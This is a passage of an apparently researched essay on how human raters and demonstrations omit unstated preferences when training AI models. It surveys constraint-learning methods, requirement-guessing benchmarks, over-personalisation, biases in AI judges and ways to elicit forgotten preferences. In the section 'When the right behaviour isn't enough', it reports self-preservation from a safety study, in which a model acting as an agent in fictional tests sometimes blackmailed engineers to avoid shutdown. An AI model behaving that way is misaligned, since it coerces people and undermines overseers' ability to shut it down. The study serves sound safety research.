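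The method also requires knowledge of how objects behave and roughly how long Alice has been acting, as well as a handwritten list of relevant features. That list included the number of broken vases, so the designer had to think of the vase even if Alice forgot to mention it. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the handwritten features with learned ones and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of an expert performing it. This removes some of the designer's work, but reproducing a skill doesn't show that the method can discover a rule.

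Some preferences leave no such evidence because people did nothing to satisfy them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. We want it there, but a robot that attributes the state of the world to human effort would not learn that we want oxygen from the fact that it is present.

### Learning the rule without breaking it

More recent methods can handle complicated robots as well as small grids. Safe demonstrations contain no examples of what is forbidden, so some methods let a system explore and break rules during training, or use recordings that may contain violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead simulates the missing violations.

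Their method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results, and keeps the alternatives that earn more reward than the expert did. If the expert chose the best permitted actions, these alternatives must break a rule. A neural network learns to mark them as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed. The network also learns from the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints, which require that any small improvement on the expert's path violate a constraint.

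In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas the method predicted overlapped much more closely with the real ones than an earlier method's did (0.71 against 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match). On five simulated robots, it reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier method, which had also learned from possibly unsafe recordings. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps.

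The argument fails if the expert overlooked a better action that was permitted, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect its assumptions to hold exactly. The simulation can also be wrong about actions far from those in the demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately.

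These methods also usually need to know the reward. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so researchers commonly assume the reward is known and infer only the constraints. For example, the walker may go around the flower bed to protect the flowers, or because the longer path has a better view.

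This is a serious obstacle for language models. A robot's designer can often measure speed or distance, but nobody has a formula for a good reply to a complaint, so developers ask raters. A developer could try using a reward model trained on comparisons as the known reward. Drafts that it scored above an expert's reply, including a warm draft that names Mrs Okafor, would then be suspected of breaking a constraint. But many of them would score higher because they were better than the expert's reply. People can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, so the assumption that the expert did the best permitted thing is much weaker for writing than for a robot task such as walking.

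### What writers put in and leave out

The instructions writers receive influence which possibilities come to mind. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the workers' instructions shared a simple wording pattern, and about 61% of the questions in the datasets repeated it. In one dataset, about 36% of the example questions asked for a name in the same way, and so did 59% of the workers' questions.

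For two of the tasks, the researchers compared questions written with and without examples in the instructions. The dominant pattern was much less common without the examples, which suggests that the task itself doesn't fully explain it. Models trained only on questions that fitted the patterns did worse on other questions, although the larger models had less difficulty.

This is indirect evidence about omitted preferences, because it shows that examples can narrow what people write, not that writers drop rules they care about. If a company gave its writers only warm, detailed replies as examples, it might get more warmth and detail, but the study doesn't show whether it would get less discretion.

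What writers demonstrate also depends on the requests they receive. A message about a broken kettle makes them think of refunds. If no customer in the training set asks who else had the fault, no writer can demonstrate how to decline. And if writers can't see other customers' records, they can't disclose them, so the fact that they don't isn't evidence of their preferences.

Suppose a company has 1,000 replies from workers with access to customer records, and none of the replies names another customer. If workers without a privacy rule would name one in 1% of replies, the chance of finding no such reply among 1,000 is about 0.004%, so finding none is strong evidence of a rule. If they would do so in only 0.01% of replies, the chance is about 90%, and finding none is almost no evidence of a rule.

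Standard training on demonstrations doesn't make this calculation. It makes the demonstrated text more likely, and therefore other text less likely, without working out which alternatives the writer avoided. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues come closer in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024). Their method trains a model briefly on a handful of demonstrations, has it write drafts for the same requests, and treats each demonstration as better than the drafts. It then repeats the process with new drafts from the improved model.

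This could help with background constraints. If the model's draft names Mrs Okafor and the worker's reply doesn't, the pair favours discretion even though nobody noticed the name. But the two texts also differ in many other ways, and a few pairs can't show which differences matter. The model also has to break a constraint in a draft before a pair can favour keeping it. Fresh drafts seem to matter. In one test judged by GPT-4, the method's win rate fell from 70% to 57% when it collected drafts only at the start.

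In a 16-person study, participants wrote or edited four emails as demonstrations. They then compared emails that different methods had produced for new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each one.

| How the model learned what the participant wanted | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, treated as better than the model's drafts | 68.8% |
| Demonstrations, with standard training | 55.5% |
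| Demonstrations, included in the request to GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| Instructions to GPT-4 that the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| No information about the participant's preferences | 27.3% |

Many participants were doctoral students who had experience instructing language models, but their written instructions still did worse than the best method that used their demonstrations. This suggests that people's writing contains preferences they struggle to put into words. Most of these preferences were probably about style, since the unwanted emails often contained stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well". The participants also judged the results by pairwise comparison, so their choices might not have shown whether a method had learned a rule they weren't thinking about.

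Shaikh and colleagues report that demonstrations were about ten times as efficient as pairwise comparisons for learning an individual's preferences. They measured how well the emails suited the participants overall, not how many of the participants' forgotten constraints the model learned.

### When the right behaviour isn't enough

A model can behave badly in situations its training left out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. In fictional tests where Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers think the main cause was this gap in the training, which left the model to fall back on patterns from its original training text.

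They then trained the model on about 10,000 demonstrations that resembled the tests. In each one, an AI model had a chance to do something unethical to achieve its goal and didn't take it. These demonstrations met the main condition for inferring a constraint, because each included a tempting alternative. But they reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Demonstrations in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

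The weaker demonstrations often ignored the unethical option without comment. An observer who knew about the option could have inferred a rule, but a model trained to imitate the response may not learn one. The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, so the training situations didn't have to match the tests if the answers explained the principles.

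AI models wrote these demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure what human writers leave out. It still suggests that developers should ask writers to explain why they avoided an option. That works only if writers know they avoided something, and a worker who is discreet out of habit may not notice doing so.

### Which gaps does each kind of feedback fill?

Demonstrations can repair some of the omissions in comparisons, but they share others and add a few of their own.

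| Situation | Pairwise comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a reason or a chance to break the rule | No evidence of the rule | No evidence of the rule |
| Breaking the rule is tempting, and the person avoids it out of habit | Evidence only if the rater notices the breach in a draft | Evidence, if the developer knows what the alternatives were |
| The person overlooks a breach | The rule looks unimportant | The demonstration contains the breach, and the system may copy it |
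| The person lacks the relevant facts | The rater can't recognise the breach | The writer may break the rule unknowingly, or be unable to break it |
| The person always obeys the rule | Doesn't show how much the rule matters | Doesn't show how much the rule matters |

Demonstrations are most useful in the second row. A model can learn the privacy rule from a comparison only if someone produces an indiscreet draft and raters object to it, but a worker's discreet reply can provide evidence of the rule even if neither happens.

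Demonstrations also determine where reinforcement learning starts. In the earlier example, training with a penalty strength β of 0.1 raised the share of replies that name another customer from 0.1% to 96%. If better demonstrations had cut the starting share to 0.001%, the same training would have raised it to 18%. With β at 0.05, the share would have exceeded 99.9% even from that lower start.

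## Can AI models supply what human raters leave out?

Raters and writers tell a language model some of what people want, but the model also learns this before it receives any feedback, from a huge body of text in which people state rules, follow them and complain when somebody breaks them. This earlier learning is the strongest reply to the worry about omitted preferences. If the model has already learned that a company shouldn't pass on a customer's address, it matters much less that no rater mentioned it.

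### What a model knows before anyone rates it

Law and custom fill in the terms that a contract leaves out, and a model that has read about thousands of broken agreements might be able to fill them in too. Training would then only have to get the model to act on norms it can already describe, which should take far less feedback than teaching those norms from scratch. For example, a developer can simply write "respect people's privacy" because the model has already learned most of what the phrase covers.

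Training text can reveal rules that raters' comparisons miss. People seldom write down a rule while everybody keeps it, but they write a lot about it after somebody breaks it, in complaints, news stories and court judgments. The text can therefore contain plenty of evidence that people value discretion, even when every draft that raters compare is discreet and their choices reveal nothing about it. Text should be least informative about rules that nobody has yet had a chance to break, breaches that nobody discovers, and preferences peculiar to one person or company.

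Anthropic openly relies on its models to recognize preferences that people don't state. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists what they should look for in a request. Besides a person's immediate desires and final goals, the list includes "background desiderata", which are implicit standards and preferences that a response should meet and that the person might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. For example, someone who wants help with a program probably doesn't want Claude to switch to a different programming language.

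Background desiderata are close to background constraints, though they also include milder preferences. The point that people don't mention them when asked fits Bond and colleagues' finding that students left out more than half of the objectives they later endorsed. In the constitution, however, background desiderata belong to the people Claude is working for. If Claude drafted replies for the kettle company, the company's privacy rule would be one of them. Claude would consider Mrs Okafor's own wish for privacy separately, because it should also give weight to the interests of third parties.

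Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing rules, which often don't cover every situation. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they keep a few for cases where errors would be severe. They also worry about how a model generalises from a narrow rule. A model that learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

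OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), has no single term for background desiderata, but two of its principles address similar concerns. One is that models should interpret instructions in light of the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" of users, developers, third parties and OpenAI. The other is that models should assume users generally want what an average, reasonable person would want, and should avoid asking trivial questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to these two principles in the *Model Spec*'s August 2026 edition.

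OpenAI also limits what a model may do with a preference it has inferred. The model can use unstated goals to interpret an instruction, but it must not pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically implies. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say to the colleague but must never send the message itself. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should avoid steps that are hard to undo. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it might offer to archive them instead.

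Assuming an average, reasonable person works well for recovering constraints that nearly everyone holds, but poorly for unusual ones, such as a company's promise never to mention that a product has had other faults. Both documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how they actually behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

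### How often do models guess an unstated requirement?

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models meet requirements that developers leave out of their prompts. They had models explain code, advise travellers and write product descriptions. For each task, they assembled 20 plausible requirements, wrote prompts that stated ten of them, and checked the outputs against all 20. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it.

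| Type of requirement | Share guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Requirements about format | 70.7% |
| Requirements that apply only in some cases | 22.9% |
| Requirements found in developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |

Models did best on things almost every developer wants, such as a summary at the start. They did worst on conditional requirements, such as a warning about the weather when it might spoil a trip. Many background constraints are also conditional. The kettle company's privacy rule matters only when a reply could mention another customer, so the 22.9% is probably a better guide to it than the average.

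The low figure doesn't show that models have failed to learn common norms. A model that gave the weather warning nine times out of ten would still miss the 98% bar. Many of the requirements were also debatable. GPT-4o extracted or proposed them, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three people considered important. If the other two didn't care about a requirement, a model that fails to guess it hasn't missed a common norm.

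Models' guesses about unstated requirements were also less stable than their responses to explicit instructions. When a developer replaced a model with a newer version, 5.9% of unstated requirements regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit different values from different base models is consistent with this. A company might get discretion from one model without asking for it and lose it with the next, and nobody would be testing for it because it was never a written requirement.

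Writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, performance could fall by 19% as the prompt stated more requirements, because the models struggled to follow them all at once. Choosing and wording the requirements according to what the model failed to do unprompted worked better, raising performance by 4.8% on average. One version of this method also shortened prompts by 43%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may cope better with long lists. But a developer still has to think of a requirement before testing whether a model meets it.

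### When a model has to act on what it knows

An AI agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing text, has more opportunities to break an unstated rule. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models as agents on a simulated iPhone. In one of its 205 scenarios, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. An agent that only connected the AirPods would leave the phone in stereo with the balance far to the right, so the two people wouldn't hear the same thing. A good agent also switches to mono, centres the balance, and restarts the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes.

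Other scenarios involve more serious constraints. A user who asks the agent to delete old documents doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. A user who asks it to forward an email thread to a new supplier doesn't want the supplier to read internal comments about pricing.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. On average, it met 72.7% of a scenario's criteria, so many of its failures were partial. Neither figure measures how often models miss unstated requirements in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty. A language model drafted each scenario and made it harder whenever the agent being tested succeeded. The researchers then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

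This selection alone can make good models look much worse. If five models each passed 99% of candidate scenarios and failed independently, the researchers would discard the 95% of scenarios that all five passed. Each model would pass only about 80% of the remaining scenarios, even before anyone made them harder.

Comparisons between models are more informative, though the choice of models used to build the scenarios may have affected them too. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. Extra reasoning time raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

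Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts to see why they fell short, focusing on cases where the agent could have found the information it needed. Some agents never looked at the calendar or the current settings. Others turned on the main feature but not the settings it depended on, or made a permanent change without checking whether it should be temporary. An agent may know that a patient awaiting news from a hospital wants emergency calls to get through and still fail because it doesn't open the calendar, much as a rater might skim past Mrs Okafor's name.

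*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for planning trips whose tasks weren't selected by whether models failed them. Each request gives a budget, dates and destinations. Most also describe the traveller, for example as disabled or travelling with children, without listing the facilities such a traveller would need. A fixed table assigns facilities to each of 13 types of traveller, and a program checks whether the bookings provide them.

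GPT-5.6 was the strongest of 15 agents. It named only real flights, hotels and attractions on about 95% of the 533 trips that had a solution, but it missed at least one unstated need on 53.7% of the trips where that check applied. Its next most common failure, leaving too little time to travel between places, occurred on 13.3%. Missing unstated needs was one of the two most common failures for all 15 agents.

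Some of this gap comes from the strict pass mark, which requires the agent to satisfy every type of traveller, for every kind of booking, in every city. If a trip involved 12 such checks and an agent passed each one independently 94% of the time, it would still fail on 52% of trips. The needs also come from the researchers' table rather than from travellers, and some parents would be happy without the facility it requires. Still, each of these trips had a solution that met every need, and the agents could search hotels and attractions by their facilities. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in July 2026, and later models may do better.

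Models can't infer some preferences from general knowledge. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models interview a simulated client who wanted a website. Each of the 101 projects began with a short description that left out details the client cared about, and the client revealed them only in response to suitable questions. The best model uncovered 32% of the missing details. Models had moderate success finding out how the site should work and what it should contain, but almost no success finding out how it should look.

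We would expect knowledge of norms to help least with style. Almost everyone who commissions an online shop wants the payment page to work, but no convention determines whether they want it in green. A model can only guess such preferences or ask about them, and these models rarely asked. Prompting them to reason step by step made their questioning more efficient but didn't reliably uncover more of what the client wanted.

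### Preferences applied where they don't belong

A model that infers preferences users haven't stated can get them wrong. Many chatbots now store what they learn about a user and draw on it later. If a user likes jokes in casual conversation, the chatbot may put jokes in a letter to their bank about a missed payment. Researchers call this over-personalisation, which means applying a preference in a context where it is inappropriate.

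Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated why models over-personalize. They gave models a request and several of the user's preferences, only some of which suited the occasion. Depending on the version of the test, the model only decided which preferences applied, only wrote the response, or stated its decisions and then wrote the response. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 10 on how strongly it reflected the unsuitable preferences. The table shows the results on one of their benchmarks.

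| Model | Unsuitable preferences rejected when only deciding | Leakage when only writing | Leakage when deciding first, then writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.4 | 1.8 |

Gemma almost always identified the preferences it should leave out, but then used them anyway. Stating the decision first helped every model, though it also led Gemma to reject preferences it should have used. The smallest model still did poorly. When it was told it would also have to write a response, it rejected only 19% of the unsuitable preferences, down from 84%.

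Jang and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. For each preference they compute

score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

and the model applies the preference if the score is above zero. To take invented numbers, suppose suitable preferences average +2 and unsuitable ones −2. If something adds 3 to every score, the averages become +5 and +1. The model now applies nearly everything, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Subtracting 3 from every score would fix the problem.

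The models behaved much like this. Telling them they would have to write an answer moved their scores towards "apply" but left their ability to distinguish the two groups largely intact. Subtracting one fixed number from the scores, estimated from separate examples, reduced the leakage and mostly preserved the use of suitable preferences. More reasoning didn't help in the one model where the researchers varied the amount. All of these models are small or medium-sized, so the largest commercial models might behave differently.

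These results qualify the claim that models can supply what raters forget. The models had the relevant knowledge and could state it when asked directly, but they used it too little in what they wrote. People who left out an objective and then recognised it on a master list had a similar difficulty, although the causes may be quite different. Developers who train a model to act on more unstated preferences could also make it act on more wrong ones, and a benchmark that counts only missed needs would not reveal this.

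### Do AI judges notice more than people?

A developer could also use a model's knowledge during training by having an AI judge, rather than a person, compare the drafts. An AI judge doesn't get bored after reading many replies, and it can cheaply check every draft against a long list of rules. It is less clear whether it would notice a breach it hadn't been told to look for. The available experiments mostly test the easier task of following a criterion stated in the judge's instructions.

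*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models as judges. The judges first chose between pairs of replies to open-ended questions. Another model then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and the judges evaluated the pair again. Their preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the replies side by side, but in only 9% when they scored each reply separately.

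In a more controlled test, both replies followed all the formatting instructions and differed only in style. The judges had to assess only the formatting. They gave the two replies the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they scored them separately, but called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared them.

Separate scoring therefore looks less vulnerable to salient but irrelevant attributes. But low flip rates could also reflect a lack of sensitivity, since a judge that gave every reply a 7 would always record ties and never flip. Tripathi and colleagues point out that their test with open-ended questions doesn't measure accuracy.

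In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of AI judges by comparing their verdicts with human ones on two sets of replies. One set contained ordinary replies, and the other contained 319 adversarial pairs, in which one reply followed the instruction and the other looked impressive but didn't. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. In the PRePair method, the judge comments on each reply separately before comparing them.

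| Judge | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared | Adversarial, PRePair | Ordinary, scored separately | Ordinary, compared | Ordinary, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 54 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 78 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 81 | 55 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 86 | 52 | 69 | 70 |

The AI judges did better on ordinary replies when they compared them, but worse on adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, so the impressive reply was misleading it. This pattern resembles Hsee's results with people, in which attributes that are easy to judge alone lose influence in a comparison. Whether a reply does what the user asked is often such an attribute. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, the difference between the methods was only two percentage points. Ties may also explain part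 of the result for ordinary replies, because human judges could declare a tie on those and a coarse scale also produces ties.

When the judges chose the wrong reply, they had often identified its flaws. Jeong and colleagues prompted them to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both replies before choosing, then read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the reply it went on to prefer, so it had underweighted the flaw rather than missed it. Requiring explanations didn't fix this, and accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell for four of six judges when they had to explain first.

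PRePair did better, raising average accuracy on the adversarial pairs from about 60% to 71% across the six judges. When the judges wrote the same kind of comments while looking at both replies, the average was only 63%. Most of the benefit therefore came from considering each reply on its own. All six judges date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer AI judges can still be distracted, at least when they listen to speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six AI judges of speech quality, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed one feature of a recording at a time and had 15 people judge a sample of the same pairs. The table shows how often the changed version won, counting a tie as half a win. The AI figures average the five judges that could make comparisons.

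| Changed version | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Same speech, 6 decibels louder | 61% | 58% |
| Same meaning in fuller wording | 55% | 71% |
| Happy delivery instead of neutral | 41% | 53% |
| Sad delivery instead of neutral | 22% | 40% |

People and the judges both leaned towards the louder clip, people slightly more so, even though volume doesn't improve speech. The judges favoured fuller wording much more strongly than people did. Length alone doesn't explain this preference, since adding silence to the short version or repeating it didn't make it win. The human figures are rough, because only 12 of the pairs tested loudness and 18 tested wording.

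These effects were clearest when the judges compared two clips. They often didn't show when the judges scored each clip separately, partly because some judges gave both clips the same score. In their explanations, the judges rarely named the feature that had changed the verdict. One judge never mentioned loudness, although loudness affected its choices. A developer reading its explanations would read that a clip had better "prosody" or "naturalness", and would have no reason to check the volume.

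AI judges therefore share some of people's susceptibility to whatever stands out, and they have a few tendencies of their own. They are also easily persuaded to abandon a correct verdict, as Wu found. None of these experiments measured how many people and how many AI judges objected to a deliberate breach of an unstated rule, so they can't show whether people or AI judges would be more likely to catch Mrs Okafor's name.

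Even an AI judge that noticed as much as the average rater could be a worse source of feedback, because it would repeat its oversights. Different people overlook different things, and in the earlier example of training on fresh comparisons, a minority of attentive raters was enough to prevent most disclosures. A single AI judge is more likely to react the same way to similar drafts. If it recognises "Mrs Okafor of 12 Mill Lane" as a breach, it may reject nearly every such draft, which would be better than any group of tired raters. But it may also accept nearly every draft that mentions "a lady at the top of Mill Lane" if it sees nothing wrong with that phrase, and the reward model would then have no minority of objections to learn from.

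## Which ways of collecting feedback bring out forgotten preferences?

If an AI judge doesn't flag "a lady at the top of Mill Lane", the developer needs another way to learn that people would object. Raters may never have thought about neighbours recognising her, may have seen only drafts that don't mention her, or may have skimmed past the phrase. Each problem requires a different change to how the developer collects feedback.

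### When the aim doesn't come to mind

After finding that students left out about half of their own objectives, Bond and colleagues tested remedies in 2010. They first asked students who had just missed some of their objectives for buying a poster why they had missed them. Of 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% thinking too little.

The researchers then gave each of 158 MBA students one of three forms for listing their objectives in choosing a business school. One form had only blank lines, another had headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs", and the third began with four examples, all about reputation, ranking or teaching quality. Afterwards the students ticked objectives on a master list, as in the earlier studies.

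| Form | Objectives listed | Ticked later, but not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 10.5 (adjusted for the examples) | 10.8 |

The headings led students to write longer lists but not more complete ones, apparently because they described their aims more specifically. The examples seem to have made students forget more. Memory researchers have found that showing people part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. But the matching step may explain some of the increase. Students given blank lines thought of an average of 2.2 of the four examples themselves. If students who saw the examples didn't count them as their own, that alone would add about 2.2 objectives to the number they missed.

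Warning people that they typically list less than half of their significant objectives worked better. In another experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. They then got a second chance to list objectives, and most of them read this warning first.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list, with no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
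| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones, at 7.2 and 7.3 out of 9. But they had been warned that forgotten objectives were just as important, which may have influenced the ratings. Even after the successful requests, the master list reminded students of many more objectives.

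A developer could ask raters, before they see any drafts, what a reply to a complaint must and must not do, then tell them that their lists are probably half finished. This warning is easy to give and requires no knowledge of the subject. Pooling the lists would also help. If each rater has a 2% chance of mentioning privacy, as in PRISM's open answers, the chance that nobody mentions it is 78% with 12 raters, 13% with 100 and 0.2% with 300. Somebody would then have to read 300 lists and ask other raters whether a rule that only a few people mentioned is widely shared.

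A language model can also ask the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each of the 388 participants would answer new cases, based on what that person had provided.

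Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in every setting, although the difference in the bread task could be due to chance. The other kinds of question had more mixed results. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

The email task shows why questions can help. One person wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Another, when asked whether there should be a limit on length, said 128 characters. This person may have already had that limit in mind or may have chosen it on the spot.

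An interview brings out a forgotten preference only if the interviewer's questions touch on it. Even models newer than GPT-4 uncovered at most 32% of the missing details when they interviewed simulated clients about websites. An interview about complaint replies might cover tone, length and refunds but not other customers' privacy. Borderline cases seem the most promising way to bring out a background constraint, because a person can object to a reply that names Mrs Okafor without first formulating the rule.

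### When the drafts don't differ

Raters can't object to a breach of confidence if no draft contains one, and they may ignore one that appears in both drafts. Collecting new comparisons during training can show raters new kinds of drafts, but mostly after a fault has become common.

One alternative is to compare replies to different requests. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) showed raters two requests, each with one reply, and asked which reply better answered its own request. They collected 2,000 human comparisons for $720, including some between two replies to the same request, and about 50,000 comparisons from ChatGPT for $100.

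Many of these replies had already won or lost an ordinary comparison with another reply to the same request. When both had won or both had lost, those results gave no reason to rank one above the other, but raters had a clear preference 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, raters failed to prefer the earlier winner 48% of the time. They chose the earlier loser 19% of the time and called a tie 28% of the time. These figures average human and AI raters.

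The reasons for a choice could also change with the reply used for comparison. When a user asked why a dog was scratching, one reply suggested dry skin and a bath. It lost to a reply that mentioned several possible causes and a visit to the vet. But it won when a rater compared it with a refusal to suggest a chilli recipe, because it had at least answered the question.

This can expose a fault that both drafts share. Suppose 1% of customers ask whether anyone else has had the same problem, and every draft written for them names another customer. Ordinary comparisons never set a discreet draft against an indiscreet one. If a share d of replies contain the fault, two replies to randomly chosen requests differ on it with probability

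2d(1 − d)

which is about 2% when d is 1%. If no reply contains the fault, however, mixing the requests doesn't help.

Comparing across requests is also harder. Agreement between human raters fell from 69% to 62% for summaries, though only from 70% to 69% for general questions. Bansal and colleagues note that very different requests, such as one about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, may be hard to compare.

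A language model trained on both kinds of comparison had a win rate 5.2 percentage points higher on summaries and 3.3 points higher on general questions than one trained only on ordinary comparisons. Part of the gain could come from having twice as much data, but a mixture of the same total size as the ordinary set still gave a 4.2-point advantage on summaries. ChatGPT both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect its own preferences.

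A more direct approach is to write drafts that break the rule on purpose. For example, one version of a reply could have no story about another customer, a second could have an anonymous story, and a third could name the customer. Comparing the three can separate effects that ordinary drafts mix together.

| Pair | What the choices measure |
|---|---|
| No story and anonymous story | The value of the story |
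| Anonymous story and named story | The cost of the name |
| No story and named story | Whether the two effects add up |

Because each pair shares everything else, the name is also easier to notice than it would be between two unrelated drafts.

To measure how much the name matters, a developer needs pairs in which raters sometimes choose the draft that includes it. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a choice provides about a weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing that draft. If the name lowers a draft's score by ten points, a comparison in which the draft's other merits made up those ten points would be about 5,500 times as informative as one in which the drafts differed only in the name. No real reply is likely to be that much warmer, so the developer might instead test a series of smaller breaches, such as initials, a street or a description, to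 find out where raters begin to object.

Somebody has to think of a rule before anyone can write a draft that breaks it, and the pooled lists from raters could help with that. The reward model may also learn to recognise an accidental sign of the editing instead of the disclosure itself, so the developer should vary how the breaches appear.

### When raters miss the difference

Raters can only object to a breach if they read it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 requests, each with two replies, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three of the 300 raters judged each pair.

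Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of replies. They reread something in 54% of trials, most often the reply they eventually chose (38% of the time, compared with 25% for the rejected one). Raters who reread replies agreed with one another more, but that doesn't show they caught more faults. Blurring the replies may also have made these raters read differently from ordinary raters.

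In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 crowdworkers asked chatbots questions. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of a reply, and some barely read the replies. A model that used these signals predicted which reply a worker preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that used only the text. The 64% is probably too high because the researchers used all their data, including the test cases, to pick the 50 most useful features. Without that selection, the accuracy was 61%.

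Mouse signals were more useful than webcam signals, partly because people have to scroll through long replies. The researchers also used predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Predictions from text and mouse signals improved the models' scores by 0.35 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone and 0.11 for the workers' own choices.

A model that learns to predict raters' choices also reproduces their oversights. If raters linger over a warm reply and miss the name in it, their mouse movements will predict their approval. A record of what raters paid attention to seems more useful for deciding what we can learn from a choice. Suppose 40% of raters read the sentence that names Mrs Okafor, and 90% of those raters reject the draft. The other 60% never reach that sentence, and 27% of them reject the draft for other reasons.

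| Raters | Reject the draft with the name |
|---|---|
| Read the sentence (40%) | 90% |
| Did not read it (60%) | 27% |
| Everyone | 52% |

The overall result looks like a near tie, but the raters who read the sentence objected strongly. Response times couldn't separate them as directly from those who didn't read it, because response times don't show which words a rater read. The comparison is still imperfect, because careful readers may be stricter about everything, and a person can look at a name without realising that it is private.

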